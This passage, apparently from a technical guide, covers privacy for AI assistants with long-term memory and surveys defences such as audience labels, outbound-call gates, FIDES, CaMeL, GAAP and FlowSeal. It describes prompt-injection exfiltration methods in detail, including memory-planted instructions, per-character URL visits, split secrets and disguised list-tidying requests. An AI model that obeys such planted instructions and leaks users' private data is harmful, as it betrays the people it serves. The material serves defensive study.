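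Liu's rule fails in case B if applied literally. Mara makes her request in private, so she is the only viewer and the program may load everything, including the treatment. The rule covers conversations but not the agent's actions. To cover outbound messages, the developer has to count the addressee as a viewer whenever the program assembles the context for a message to them.

That probably takes two model calls. The first finds out whom the meeting is with and which times are free. The second writes the email and sees only what the client is allowed to see. The first call should pass on only the name and the times, because a free-text note could mention the treatment. Checking the outbound call against the labels on its data adds a second safeguard.

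The search that loads the memories must also be able to use their labels. Zep's software copies a source's metadata onto the facts derived from it, unless the source is an ordinary chat message. Its default function for loading a user's context also doesn't accept metadata filters from the caller. A developer who relies on labels therefore has to use the filtered search or attach an access policy to the agent's key.

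### Filtering before ranking

Recall normally returns only the few items most similar to the request. If the program ranks items before filtering out forbidden ones, the forbidden items can take places that permitted ones would have filled. Zep warns against this, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect on 10,000 synthetic group conversation histories.

Unfiltered search put forbidden items into 82% of contexts, while the two labelled stores put them into none of 200,000. The zero follows from the stores' rule, so the amount of permitted evidence each method retrieved is more informative. The top five items from the labelled stores included 97.2% of the evidence the assistant needed and was allowed to use, compared with 67.4% for unfiltered search and 74.0% for a separate store for each session.

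For one type of question, Liu added as many as eight similar facts about other people. The score for unfiltered search fell from 97% to 62%, while the score for the labelled stores stayed at 97%. However, a program that ranked 20 items and then removed the forbidden ones did just as well, because eight similar facts couldn't fill 20 places. Whether filtering comes before or after ranking would matter more in a store that held years of email.

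Liu tested one keyword-based ranking method and one answering model. The guarantee also depends on identifying people correctly. If the program matches an email address to the wrong person, it will load the wrong memories even if it applies the rule correctly.

### A derived fact in place of the record

In Case B, the assistant needs some information from the record, but not all of it. It could store Mara's remark about the hospital separately from the statement that she is unavailable on Tuesdays, and load only the statement into the context for the client's email. Models tend to choose the right subject but overshare the details, so it is safer to give them an item without details.

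Under Liu's rules, the statement about Tuesdays inherits the audience of the private remark it was derived from, so at first only Mara may see it. To share it with the client, she has to declassify it by granting the client access to that particular item. The grant doesn't extend to the remark itself or to anything the assistant later derives from either item.

Jarin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a similar approach that keeps highly sensitive memories on the user's device and gives the task a less revealing version. The program should also link the two items, because the statement about Tuesdays becomes false when the treatment ends, and nobody will remember to correct it separately.

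### Recalled text as data

An item that passes the filter still shouldn't enter the context as an instruction. Zep's central rule is that memory is "evidence for a decision" and never a policy, a permission or an authorisation to act. Zep tells developers to keep recalled text out of system messages and other channels reserved for developer instructions. Otherwise the agent can give a sentence from a stranger's email the same authority as the developer's instructions. This can happen in Hermes, which automatically loads memory into the system prompt.

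If the model called a search tool to get the memory, the program should return it as that tool's result. If the program loads memory in advance, it should normally use an ordinary user-level message that presents the text as reference data. However, a defence that derives permissions from the user's messages could then treat the memory as Mara's request, as Progent did with summaries. The origin label has to identify the text as coming from memory, whatever role the message has.

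Zep concedes that no message role or delimiter makes the text safe, since the model can still follow an instruction inside it. The company reports no measurements of how much the placement helps. The placement should make case C less likely, but it does not help with case B, where the model misuses a true fact that contains no instruction.

### What summaries and wider retrieval change

Developers can also reduce exposure by storing less detail or retrieving fewer items. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study from the business-software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied both. They planted random codes in 500 sets of chat histories, introducing each code as a private session token. They measured how often the agent answered questions that depended on remembered context, and how often someone questioning it could extract a code verbatim. The extraction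 attempts ranged from direct requests to efforts to make the agent dump its memory.

| What the agent stored | Gemma 3 12B: useful recall | Codes extracted | GPT-4o-mini: useful recall | Codes extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's original messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key personal facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | **2%** |

Storing key facts cut extraction by about 60% and reduced useful recall by around five percentage points, averaged over retrieving one, three or six chunks of memory.

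When the store held original messages, retrieving six chunks instead of one raised Gemma's useful recall from 46% to 66%, but it also raised extraction from 47% to about 90%. With summaries, extraction stayed flat however many chunks the agent retrieved, because the summaries left out most of the codes.

This is reassuring for users who paste passwords into a chat, but much less so for Mara. A summariser that keeps key personal facts is unlikely to keep a random code, but it would keep her weekly hospital treatment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the codes are unlike the facts people usually want deleted. Summarising can also lose origin labels, so a program that summarises for privacy still has to copy both labels to the summary.

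### Deleting every copy

Summaries make deletion harder too. In a smaller test with 50 sets of histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original text but kept the key-fact summaries. The codes were still recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, practically the same as without deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, removing it, or replacing the code with a redaction mark each brought the rate to zero. With only 50 sets, the test could have missed a true failure rate of a few percent.

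Commercial products may have the same weakness. Jarin and colleagues deleted all memories and chat history from test accounts on five assistants, waited 48 hours and asked again. The assistants still disclosed the deleted facts at average rates of 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. Lucky guesses might explain some of this, since facts such as diet or relationship status have few possible values, but they are less likely to explain why ChatGPT disclosed a specific illness and an immigration approval.

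Therefore, if Mara asks her assistant to forget the treatment, the program has to delete the remark, every summary that mentions it and the derived statement about Tuesdays. It can find the summaries and the derived statement only if it recorded their links to the remark when it created them.

### The cost of recalling too little

A crude filter on memories makes an assistant less helpful because it withholds much of the context the assistant needs. When Pulipaka and colleagues loaded only memories above a similarity threshold, raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%. But failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter let almost no memories through. Letting another model choose the memories reduced misuse less, from 50% to 31%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose only from 19% to 27%.

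Liu's labelled stores avoided this loss because they filtered by who may see an item, which similarity can't measure. However, they also block some harmless recall. If Mara tells Anna and Ben the same news in separate chats, the assistant can't bring it up when all three are talking, because neither item's audience includes both Anna and Ben. Liu accepts this limitation because merging the audiences would mean guessing who knows what.

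Better models may also need less filtering. Claude Opus 4.5 misused irrelevant memories in 18% of the PersistBench cases and failed on only 2% of the questions that needed memory. GPT-5.2 misused them in 4% of the cases but failed on 23% of the questions that needed memory.

It makes sense for Mara's assistant to filter memories strictly by recipient and loosely by relevance. When she is the only reader, an unneeded memory usually causes nothing worse than an odd remark in an answer. When the assistant writes to a client, it should leave out anything the client isn't allowed to see, because Mara can't take back a fact the client has already read. If the message seems to need more, the assistant should ask Mara, who can supply the missing fact in a sentence.

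## Finding every path by which recalled data can leave

Recall rules limit what the model has in its context, but anything in the context can leave by any route the agent can use. Mara's assistant can send data out through its email tool, and also through tools that don't look like they send anything, such as the one that opens web pages.

The developer needs a list of these outbound paths as well as the write paths. Tool names are again a poor guide, so the developer should trace the model's text output, both its answers and its tool-call arguments, to every program that handles it. For each path, the developer records who receives the data and whether the user sees it being sent. The entries below are typical, though products differ.

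| Path | Who receives the data | Does Mara see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | Everyone addressed, including anyone copied in | In her sent messages, afterwards |
| Call to a service's API | The company that runs the service | Usually only the result |
| Shared file | Everyone with access, now or later | Only if she checks the sharing settings |
| Calendar invitation | Every guest | If she opens the event |
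| Web address | The site's operator, and any site it redirects to | Rarely |
| Search query | The search company | Only if the assistant lists its searches |
| Remote image in an answer | The operator of the image's server | Perhaps the image, but not the data in its address |
| Link preview | The operator of the linked site | The preview, after the request |
| Argument to a third-party tool | The tool's operator | Rarely |
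| Log | The developer and the company hosting the log | No |
| Message to another agent | That agent's operator, and anyone it contacts | No |

Case B can happen without the email tool. If the assistant moves the client's meeting in the calendar and writes the reason in the event description, the calendar service sends the reason to the client.

Remote images, link previews and logs can leak recalled data without a tool call. The model writes an answer, and another program then loads the image, fetches the preview or stores the text. An action gate that checks only tool calls won't catch any of these.

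### Tools that only read

Opening a web page to read it also sends data out, because the request includes the page's address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If the model has put private text into the address, the site's operator can read it in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

If a developer requires approval for tools that change something but lets read-only tools run freely, recalled data can still leave through the read-only tools. The risk depends on who can see a tool's arguments. A search through notes on Mara's own computer sends nothing to anyone, but a web search sends her words to the search company.

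Several searches together can also reveal more than any one of them alone. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that combine private company documents with web searches, and finds that they can leak the private data bit by bit through queries that each look harmless. Suppose Mara's assistant plans a trip and searches for a hotel near a certain hospital, trains on a Tuesday, and restaurants that suit a medical diet. None of the queries mentions that she is a patient, but the search company receives all three and could infer it. Checking each query separately would probably let them through, and so would a list of approved sites, since it would have to include the search engine.

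### Requests made by other programs

Messaging services such as Slack and Telegram request the page behind any link in a message to build a preview, which sends out any data in the link's address before anyone clicks. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor (not the detector of the same name), reports that OpenClaw was exposed in this way through Telegram by default. One line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns the previews off.

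Willison (2024) had already passed on a warning about this risk from Johann Rehberger, who noted that apps posting to Slack can turn off link previews for their own messages. Because the preview request comes from the messaging service, a filter on the agent's own network connection won't detect it. To test for this path, a developer can have the agent post a link to a server they control and then check that server's log for the request.

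Logs often contain everything that passed through an agent, so the developer and the hosting company may be able to read Mara's private data without any attack. Outsiders can sometimes get it too. For *OpenAI API Logs*, PromptArmor built a mock tool for checking the identity of a bank's customers. A planted instruction made the model include an image in its answer, with the customer's data in the image's address. The tool's filter blocked the answer and flagged the conversation for review. But when a developer opened it in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

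PromptArmor reported this in November 2025. The service that handles such reports for OpenAI closed the case in December as not applicable. OpenAI reopened it in January 2026 and indicated it was working on a fix.

### Messages between agents

Data can also leave when an assistant hands part of a task to another agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no sensitive data in it, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to the agent verifying the booking.

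One benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. It tests three channels for leaks, meaning private data that the task didn't need: final answers, shared memory and messages between agents. Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and messages between agents in 68.8%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9%.

According to the paper, checks on final answers alone miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is the difference between the 68.9% of runs that leaked and the 27.2% that such checks catch, so it is a share of all runs. Among the runs that leaked, the checks miss about three in five.

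These rates measure unnecessary sharing, which isn't always disclosure to an outsider. The medical record may never leave the system if one developer runs both agents, but if another company runs the second agent, the message is an outbound call like any other. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

### Leaks behind a harmless answer

Checking the assistant's answers also misses most leaks through web requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent summarise web pages in 480 runs. The program automatically added each page's title, description and text to the context, which also held a secret key. Every page contained an instruction to send the key to an outside server in a web request. The agent sent at least one such request in 423 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives 89%). In 95% of those runs, the summary the user saw looked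 harmless. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Half of the attacks told the agent to split the key across four requests. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, averaged over the paper's configurations, compared with 99% when it had to send the key in one piece. Splitting made the leak harder to spot, because the first request contained recognisable secret data in only 26.3% of runs, compared with 96.7% when the key was sent whole. The paper also gives a rate of 15.8% for the first three requests of a split attack. By the paper's definition, this rate can't be lower than the rate for the first request alone, so the exact figures for split attacks are doubtful.

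Lan and colleagues then tested defences, with 30 runs for each. A warning in the system prompt cut the share of runs with a leak from 100% to 67%. Marking web content as untrusted data had no effect, and with both defences together, 57% of runs still leaked. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak, because the attacker's server wasn't on it. Three other filters also stopped every leak, but the evidence for them is weaker. For example, one blocked any address with the word "collect" in its path, and the paper's sample attacks use that word.

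The experiment used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view, a set-up that Lan and colleagues describe as favourable to the attacker. The 0.88 figure is therefore a poor guide to commercial products. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although the model leaked up to 100% of the time when the researchers called it through the API. The more general finding is that an answer can look harmless whatever the agent sent while preparing it, so a developer has to check the agent's requests.

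### Closing ChatGPT's exits one at a time

ChatGPT shows why an inventory has to cover every path and every version of a product. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described how Rehberger used text on a website to make ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory. In every later chat, that instruction made the Mac app load an invisible remote image whose address contained the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

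OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses in December 2023, but it ran in the user's app instead of on OpenAI's servers, and it protected only the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps later launched with the same weakness. A developer's inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each app.

In September 2024, OpenAI updated the Mac app and blocked that route for data to leave, but a website could still plant memories. Rehberger had reported the memory problem in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

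OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes how its researcher Zvika Babo got around this restriction in September 2025. The attacker supplied a complete address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these addresses unchanged, and the order of its visits spelled out the data. The requests came from OpenAI's servers. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, the researchers behind an earlier attack of this type called such threats "nearly impossible to detect" for ChatGPT's business customers.

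Radware also made the attack persist. OpenAI had already tried to separate memory from outside data with two rules. A chat that had used a connector, such as the link to Gmail, couldn't use memory afterwards, and ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's address that came from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector, and an uploaded file could still change memory. Radware stored an instruction in memory to read an email from the attacker, which contained the addresses. Because the memory item itself contained no address, scanning memory for suspicious links would not have found it.

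OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025. After the change, ChatGPT could open a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

OpenAI explained the approach in January 2026. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records public web addresses. ChatGPT may automatically open an address that exactly matches a recorded one, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. For any other address, the program either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI decided a list of trusted sites wasn't enough, because a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one and frequent false alarms lead people to click through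 warnings. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the same mechanism covers searches by its Deep Research agent.

This makes leaks harder but doesn't stop them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. Each visit to one of $n$ pages can convey up to $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 5.2 bits for 36 pages. Rehberger suggests that the agent should never visit the same address twice in a session. That would make long messages harder to send, but a single visit to one of two pages could still answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Mara is having hospital treatment.

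### From one email to a leak 100 sessions later

These demonstrations targeted one product. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often case C succeeds from start to finish across different memory designs. The attacker can only send the user an email and has no direct access to the agent's code, system prompt or memory. The attacker knows the agent's design but not the model's weights, and only learns that an attack has worked when data arrives.

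The agent is a simulated assistant that can read and search an inbox and can send, reply to and forward email. In one session it reads the attacker's email, and the content gets into memory. After up to 100 ordinary sessions, the user asks for help with a sensitive matter (finance, health, law, tax or identity documents) and gives personal details. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails those details to the attacker. The user types the private data in the last session, so memory supplies only the attacker's instruction, and restricting the recall of private memories would not prevent the leak.

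For each topic and memory design, an automated search rewrote the attack email to make it work on a practice case, and the researchers then tried the best version on four new cases. Each rate below is therefore based on 20 cases. The rates are for attacks after 100 ordinary sessions, with no defence.

| Memory design | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Keeps past conversations in the context and drops the oldest text when space runs out | **100%** | 60% |
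| Search over history | Splits conversations into 512-character pieces and loads the eight most similar to the request | 85% | 80% |
| Explicit list | Saves an item when asked to remember something, and loads the whole list every time | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | Has a model extract facts from every turn, and loads the ten most similar | 80% | **85%** |
| No memory | Starts each session afresh | 5% | 0% |

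The delay gave little protection. With Gemini, the success rate didn't decline steadily as the delay grew from 0 to 100 sessions, but it did depend on the order of the conversations. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions in 20 ways, the attack on the full-history design succeeded every time in 14 of the orders and much less often in the other six.

Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 without changes. They succeeded in 70% of cases with search over history, 35% with full history, 5% with the explicit list and 0% with Mem0. Piet and colleagues expect attacks tuned to GPT-5 to do better.

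The user's first request may have helped the attacker. In the paper's printed example, the user asks the assistant to repeat the unread emails word for word, which puts the attacker's whole text into the assistant's reply, where it can be stored. A summary of the inbox might not have preserved the instruction as well.

### Four defences and the tasks they break

Piet and colleagues tested two defences that restrict writing to memory. One stores only the user's own messages, and the other blocks all writes for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox. A third defence cuts every memory item to 80 characters, so that an attacker's instruction is less likely to be stored whole.

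The fourth is a label policy much like Biba's low-water mark policy, applied to whole sessions. Reading the inbox or recalling a tainted item taints the session and everything the assistant stores afterwards, and the program then blocks all sending until the session ends. This stops the attack because the attacker's text is tainted when the assistant stores it, so recalling it taints the later session and the program blocks the email to the attacker.

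On Gemini, the attack success rate fell to between 5% and 10% when the program stored only the user's messages, and to at most 5% when it blocked writes after inbox access. The label policy reduced the rate to zero with every memory design. The length limit was much weaker because the attacker could write shorter instructions. Attacks still succeeded 20% of the time with Mem0, 30% with search over history and 85% with the explicit list. On GPT-5-mini, attacks still succeeded only against the length limit with search over history, 15% of the time.

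The few attacks that succeeded against Gemini when writes were blocked may not have involved memory. Gemini also leaked in 5% of cases with no memory, perhaps because the assistant opened the malicious email again in the last session. The label policy covers that route too. Each rate comes from only 20 cases, so a rate of zero is weak evidence by itself. If the true success rate were 10%, 20 independent cases would still show no successes about 12% of the time.

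The defences differ most in what they stop the user from doing. The next table shows Gemini's success on harmless tasks with search over history.

| Task | No defence | Only user's messages | No writes after inbox | 80 characters | Label policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall something from long ago | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
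| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | **25%** | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall details from a session that read the inbox | 100% | 100% | **0%** | 95% | 100% |
| Reply to an email with dictated text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | **0%** |
| Reply using details from a session that read the inbox | 95% | 100% | **0%** | 75% | **0%** |
| Reply using facts from earlier trusted sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

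Piet and colleagues describe the task in the last row as reading an email and then replying to it, and they expected the label policy to block the reply. Since the policy scored 100%, the test may not have required the assistant to read the inbox before sending.

Which defence preserves the most useful work depends on what the user does. Piet and colleagues propose weights for three kinds of user, which they describe as plausible scenarios, not data. With their weights for a user who mainly handles email, storing only the user's messages preserves about 90% of the useful work in the table. The label policy and blocking writes after inbox access each preserve 72%. For a user who mostly needs recall, they found that blocking writes after inbox access gave the best balance.

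Mara's work is closer to the first kind, but the 90% figure probably overstates how well storing only her messages would work for her. The agent did just as well on the two tasks about inbox sessions when it stored only the user's messages, so the facts it needed must have come from the user, not the emails. Under this rule, the agent would lose a genuine notice that Norden has changed banks unless Mara repeated it. It would also trust anything she pastes into the chat, including an attacker's email.

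The label policy has a different drawback. If Mara asked her assistant to read an email and answer it, she would have to send the reply herself, even if she had dictated every word. Checking the labels on each call's data, instead of blocking every call in a tainted session, could allow some of these replies.

The policy's guarantee also depends on the inventory of tools that can send data out, because its proof starts from that list. In this experiment, the list contained only the three tools that send, reply to and forward email. If the developer later added web search and classed it as read-only, a planted instruction could make the agent send Mara's tax details out in a search query, and the policy would not block it.

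## Checking each outbound call against the labels on its data

The label policy that Piet and colleagues tested stopped every attack, but once the assistant had read the inbox, the policy blocked all email for the rest of the session. An action gate can be more selective if it checks the data in each call against the people who will receive it. Because the gate is ordinary code, it still runs when the model has included information that a client shouldn't see.

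### How the check works

The gate first works out who will receive the data. It reads this from the call's arguments, such as the addresses in an email's copy field, and from the service's records, such as the members of a group chat. The company that runs Mara's email service also sees her messages. The developer can add the company to the reader sets or, as in the example below, treat it as part of Mara's system.

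Next, the gate collects the reader set of everything that influenced the call. This includes the values in the arguments and whatever the model had in its context when it wrote them. If the reader sets are $R_1,\dots,R_n$ and the recipients are $A$, the gate allows the call only if

$$A\subseteq R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_n.$$

In case B, Mara asks the assistant to move a client's Tuesday meeting, and the assistant recalls her hospital treatment.

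| What the email draws on | Permitted readers | Result for an email to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | {Mara, client} | |
| Treatment record | {Mara} | |
| Meeting and treatment record | {Mara, client} ∩ {Mara} = **{Mara}** | **Blocked** |
| "Unavailable on Tuesday", released by Mara | {Mara, client} | |
| Meeting and released statement | {Mara, client} ∩ {Mara, client} = **{Mara, client}** | **Allowed** |

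The last row assumes the model wrote the email without the treatment record in its context. If the model had read the record, the record's label would apply to the email too, and the gate would block it even if it said only "unavailable on Tuesday". So the program has to write the email in a fresh context, or Mara has to approve the exact text.

When a call fails the check, the gate can block it or prompt Mara for approval. It makes sense to block calls she would almost never approve, such as one to a stranger's address that came from an email, and to prompt her for those she might, such as one to a client she has known for years. If the gate returns the reason for a refusal, the model can try another way to finish the task. Payments also need an integrity check like TMA-NM's.

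*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts this kind of control with access control, which only decides whether an agent may have a resource. Its example is an agent that needs a secret key to publish software and should send the key only to the publishing service. Mara's assistant is in the same position, because it needs her treatment dates to plan her week. The paper also describes working out precise labels when data passes through a language model as an open problem. The designs below differ largely in how they deal with that problem.

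### FIDES hides data from the planner

An agent often has to move data without reading it, and FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, relies on this. The planner is the part of the agent that keeps the conversation history and queries the model. A basic planner adds every tool result to the history, and the history's label becomes at least as restrictive as the result's. So once the assistant has recalled the treatment record, everything it writes afterwards is labelled for Mara alone.

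FIDES compares the label of each tool result with the label of the history. If adding the result would tighten the history's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool. Just before the call, code replaces the name with the real value and its label, then checks the policy. The arguments can have different labels, so a developer can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing web text in its body.

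When the agent needs to know something about a hidden value, FIDES can ask an isolated model that has no tools and restrict the answer to a fixed format. The format becomes part of the answer's label. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore release a yes or no while blocking free text. In case B, the question might be whether Mara is free on Tuesday at two o'clock.

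Even a one-bit answer can be harmful if it reveals, for example, whether Mara is having hospital treatment. The answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions could reveal much of her calendar. A policy for private data would need to specify which questions the agent may ask, and how many.

The guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the stored data that look the same to an outsider, written $d_1=_{L}d_2$, and let $g$ be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Then

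$$d_1=_{L}d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_{L}g(d_2).$$

If two versions of Mara's records differ only in whether they mention the hospital, the same sequence of calls must show the client the same thing. The definition does not compare different sequences, so it does not rule out implicit flows. It also does not cover the timing of calls or the size of network messages.

Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with correct labels. By default, they label the user's messages as trusted and public. In case B, Mara mentioned her treatment in a chat, so this default would label it public and the confidentiality check would not protect it. To prevent this, a developer would have to label her remarks as private.

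Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's goal. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted 20 successes against the basic planner and 3 against FIDES, but they reviewed these by hand and rejected them. In some of the rejected cases, the attack had altered the text of an answer without changing the agent's calls. That could still matter for an agent with memory, which might store the altered text.

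| Tasks completed, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | **84.3%** |
| Basic planner, with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | **50.0%** |

Both planners stopped every attack once the policy was on, so the benefit of hiding data is that the agent can complete more tasks under the policy. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same policy, but 34 points fewer than an agent with no protection. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points. Some of the lost tasks were ones the policy was meant to block, such as making a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file.

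We can learn little about case B from these results. In the tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was private, and the agent didn't use restricted answer formats. Costa and colleagues also marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a developer of a real assistant can't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

### CaMeL fixes the program first

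CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. According to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), an isolated model writes a program for the user's task. The system tracks labels through the program and checks each disclosure against a policy that a developer wrote beforehand. For Mara's request, the program might look up the meeting, find a free time and email the client. A stranger's email could supply a wrong value to one of these steps, but it couldn't add another step.

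Programs also make labels more precise. If a program builds a message from the client's name and a new meeting time, the message depends only on those two values, whatever else the program has read. But if the program asks a model to write the message from several private documents, the message must carry the labels of all of them.

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request is honest, the labels are correct, and the model writes a correct program as long as it hasn't seen untrusted data. A "Summarize with AI" button would break the first assumption. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the restricted Python CaMeL uses for its plans still has features that make information flow hard to analyse, such as errors that redirect the program. It recommends a language designed for security.

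Stanley and colleagues measured CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo with GPT-5. CaMeL completed 64.6% of tasks when it had one attempt at writing the program and 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times, compared with 80.1% for an unprotected agent. A rewritten program may repeat calls that already took effect, such as sending an email. Stanley and colleagues didn't run their attacks against CaMeL, so their tests don't measure how well it protects data.

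A fixed program also can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "do what this file says". *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a program call the model again after reading something. The model then writes another program, which must obey the same rules or stricter ones. The rules are written as data types, and a program that passes restricted data to the wrong function fails an automatic check and never runs. The paper reports higher utility than CaMeL on AgentDojo.

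### GAAP checks generated code against the user's permissions

GAAP, Stanley and colleagues' own system, trusts neither the model nor the user's prompt. It keeps private values in a database and shows the model only their names, such as "date of birth". The model writes a program that looks up the values it needs. Before the program runs, GAAP analyses the code to find which private values could reach which outbound calls.

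Each permission covers one kind of data and one recipient. When the program is about to make a call, GAAP looks up the permissions for all the private data in the call. If Mara hasn't decided yet, GAAP pauses and asks her, then saves her answer unless she allows the release only once. GAAP guarantees that even an attacker who controls the model's output and some of the outside services learns only the private data that Mara has agreed to share with those services.

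The developer has to describe each tool, including who receives its data and what it may return later. These descriptions let GAAP prompt Mara for permission to send one file to one address. Without them, the prompt might cover sending every file on her computer to everyone she can email. GAAP relies on the descriptions being correct, so a mistake in one can lead to a leak.

GAAP also relies on users to keep private values out of their prompts. Mara's remark about her treatment would be unprotected because she typed it into a chat. She would have to enter it in the database instead, under a neutral name such as "Tuesday commitment", because the model sees the names. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't detect that Norden's new account number was false.

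The security test used 20 tasks and three prompt injections that tried to make the agent disclose a Social Security number or phone number. The attack success rate, the share of applicable tasks in which the data leaked, was 0% for GAAP on all three injections and between 75% and 100% for an unprotected agent.

One of the injections replaced the user's phone number with their social security number. A language model that judged each call approved the resulting call every time, and so did Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a policy for each call. The message looked like an ordinary email with a number in it. GAAP blocked the call because it tracked which database entry the number came from. The injection applied to only a tenth of the tasks, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measured rate.

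GAAP completed 76% of these 20 tasks, compared with 81% for the unprotected agent. On AgentDojo, GAAP completed 64.6%, compared with 80.1%. GAAP took 13% longer on average and interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, although that number should fall as it saves more answers.

### FlowSeal tracks which records the agent has touched

A recipient can also obtain private data by asking for something that looks like ordinary work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to tidy a list by deleting the false entries about a person. The remaining entries must be true, so the agent has confirmed them without writing anything. This method leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items against one defence that relied on the model to recognise requests for information.

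FlowSeal, proposed by Shim and colleagues, starts from a register of sensitive records that lists each record's owner and permitted recipients. When the agent reads something, code scans the result for these records and notes which ones the agent has accessed. A summary of several records inherits the restrictions of all of them. When the agent tries to write or share something, code checks the recipient and allows the action if the recipient is trusted or blocks it if the recipient is blacklisted. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the accessed records with the outgoing text and outputs "safe" or "blocked".

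That separate model isn't given the conversation, so the recipient can't mislead it about why the data is needed. It can still make mistakes, so Shim and colleagues prove only that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe".

They replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed. The leak rates below are for requests that disguise a disclosure as work on a shared document, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model.

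| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | **0.5%** | **72.4%** |
| No check on outbound calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Unknown recipients always blocked | 1.3% | 0% |
| Unknown recipients always allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The code ensures that a check takes place, but for unknown recipients the result depends almost entirely on the checking model. The model did well in Shim and colleagues' tests, where between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack. The list-tidying method leaked 2.3%. FlowSeal completed only slightly fewer harmless tasks than the best prompt-based defence, which completed 75.9%.

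FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was the right thing to do. In one test, the owner of the data was willing to consent and the agent only had to ask. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested records, while the four other defences delivered 61% to 86%. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. Case B might run into the same problem. The checking model has instructions to block anything it can trace to a protected record, so it might block "unavailable on Tuesday" until Mara approves it.

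In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list-tidying method leaked 34.7% of items under another defence and none under FlowSeal. The trial counted only sensitive facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

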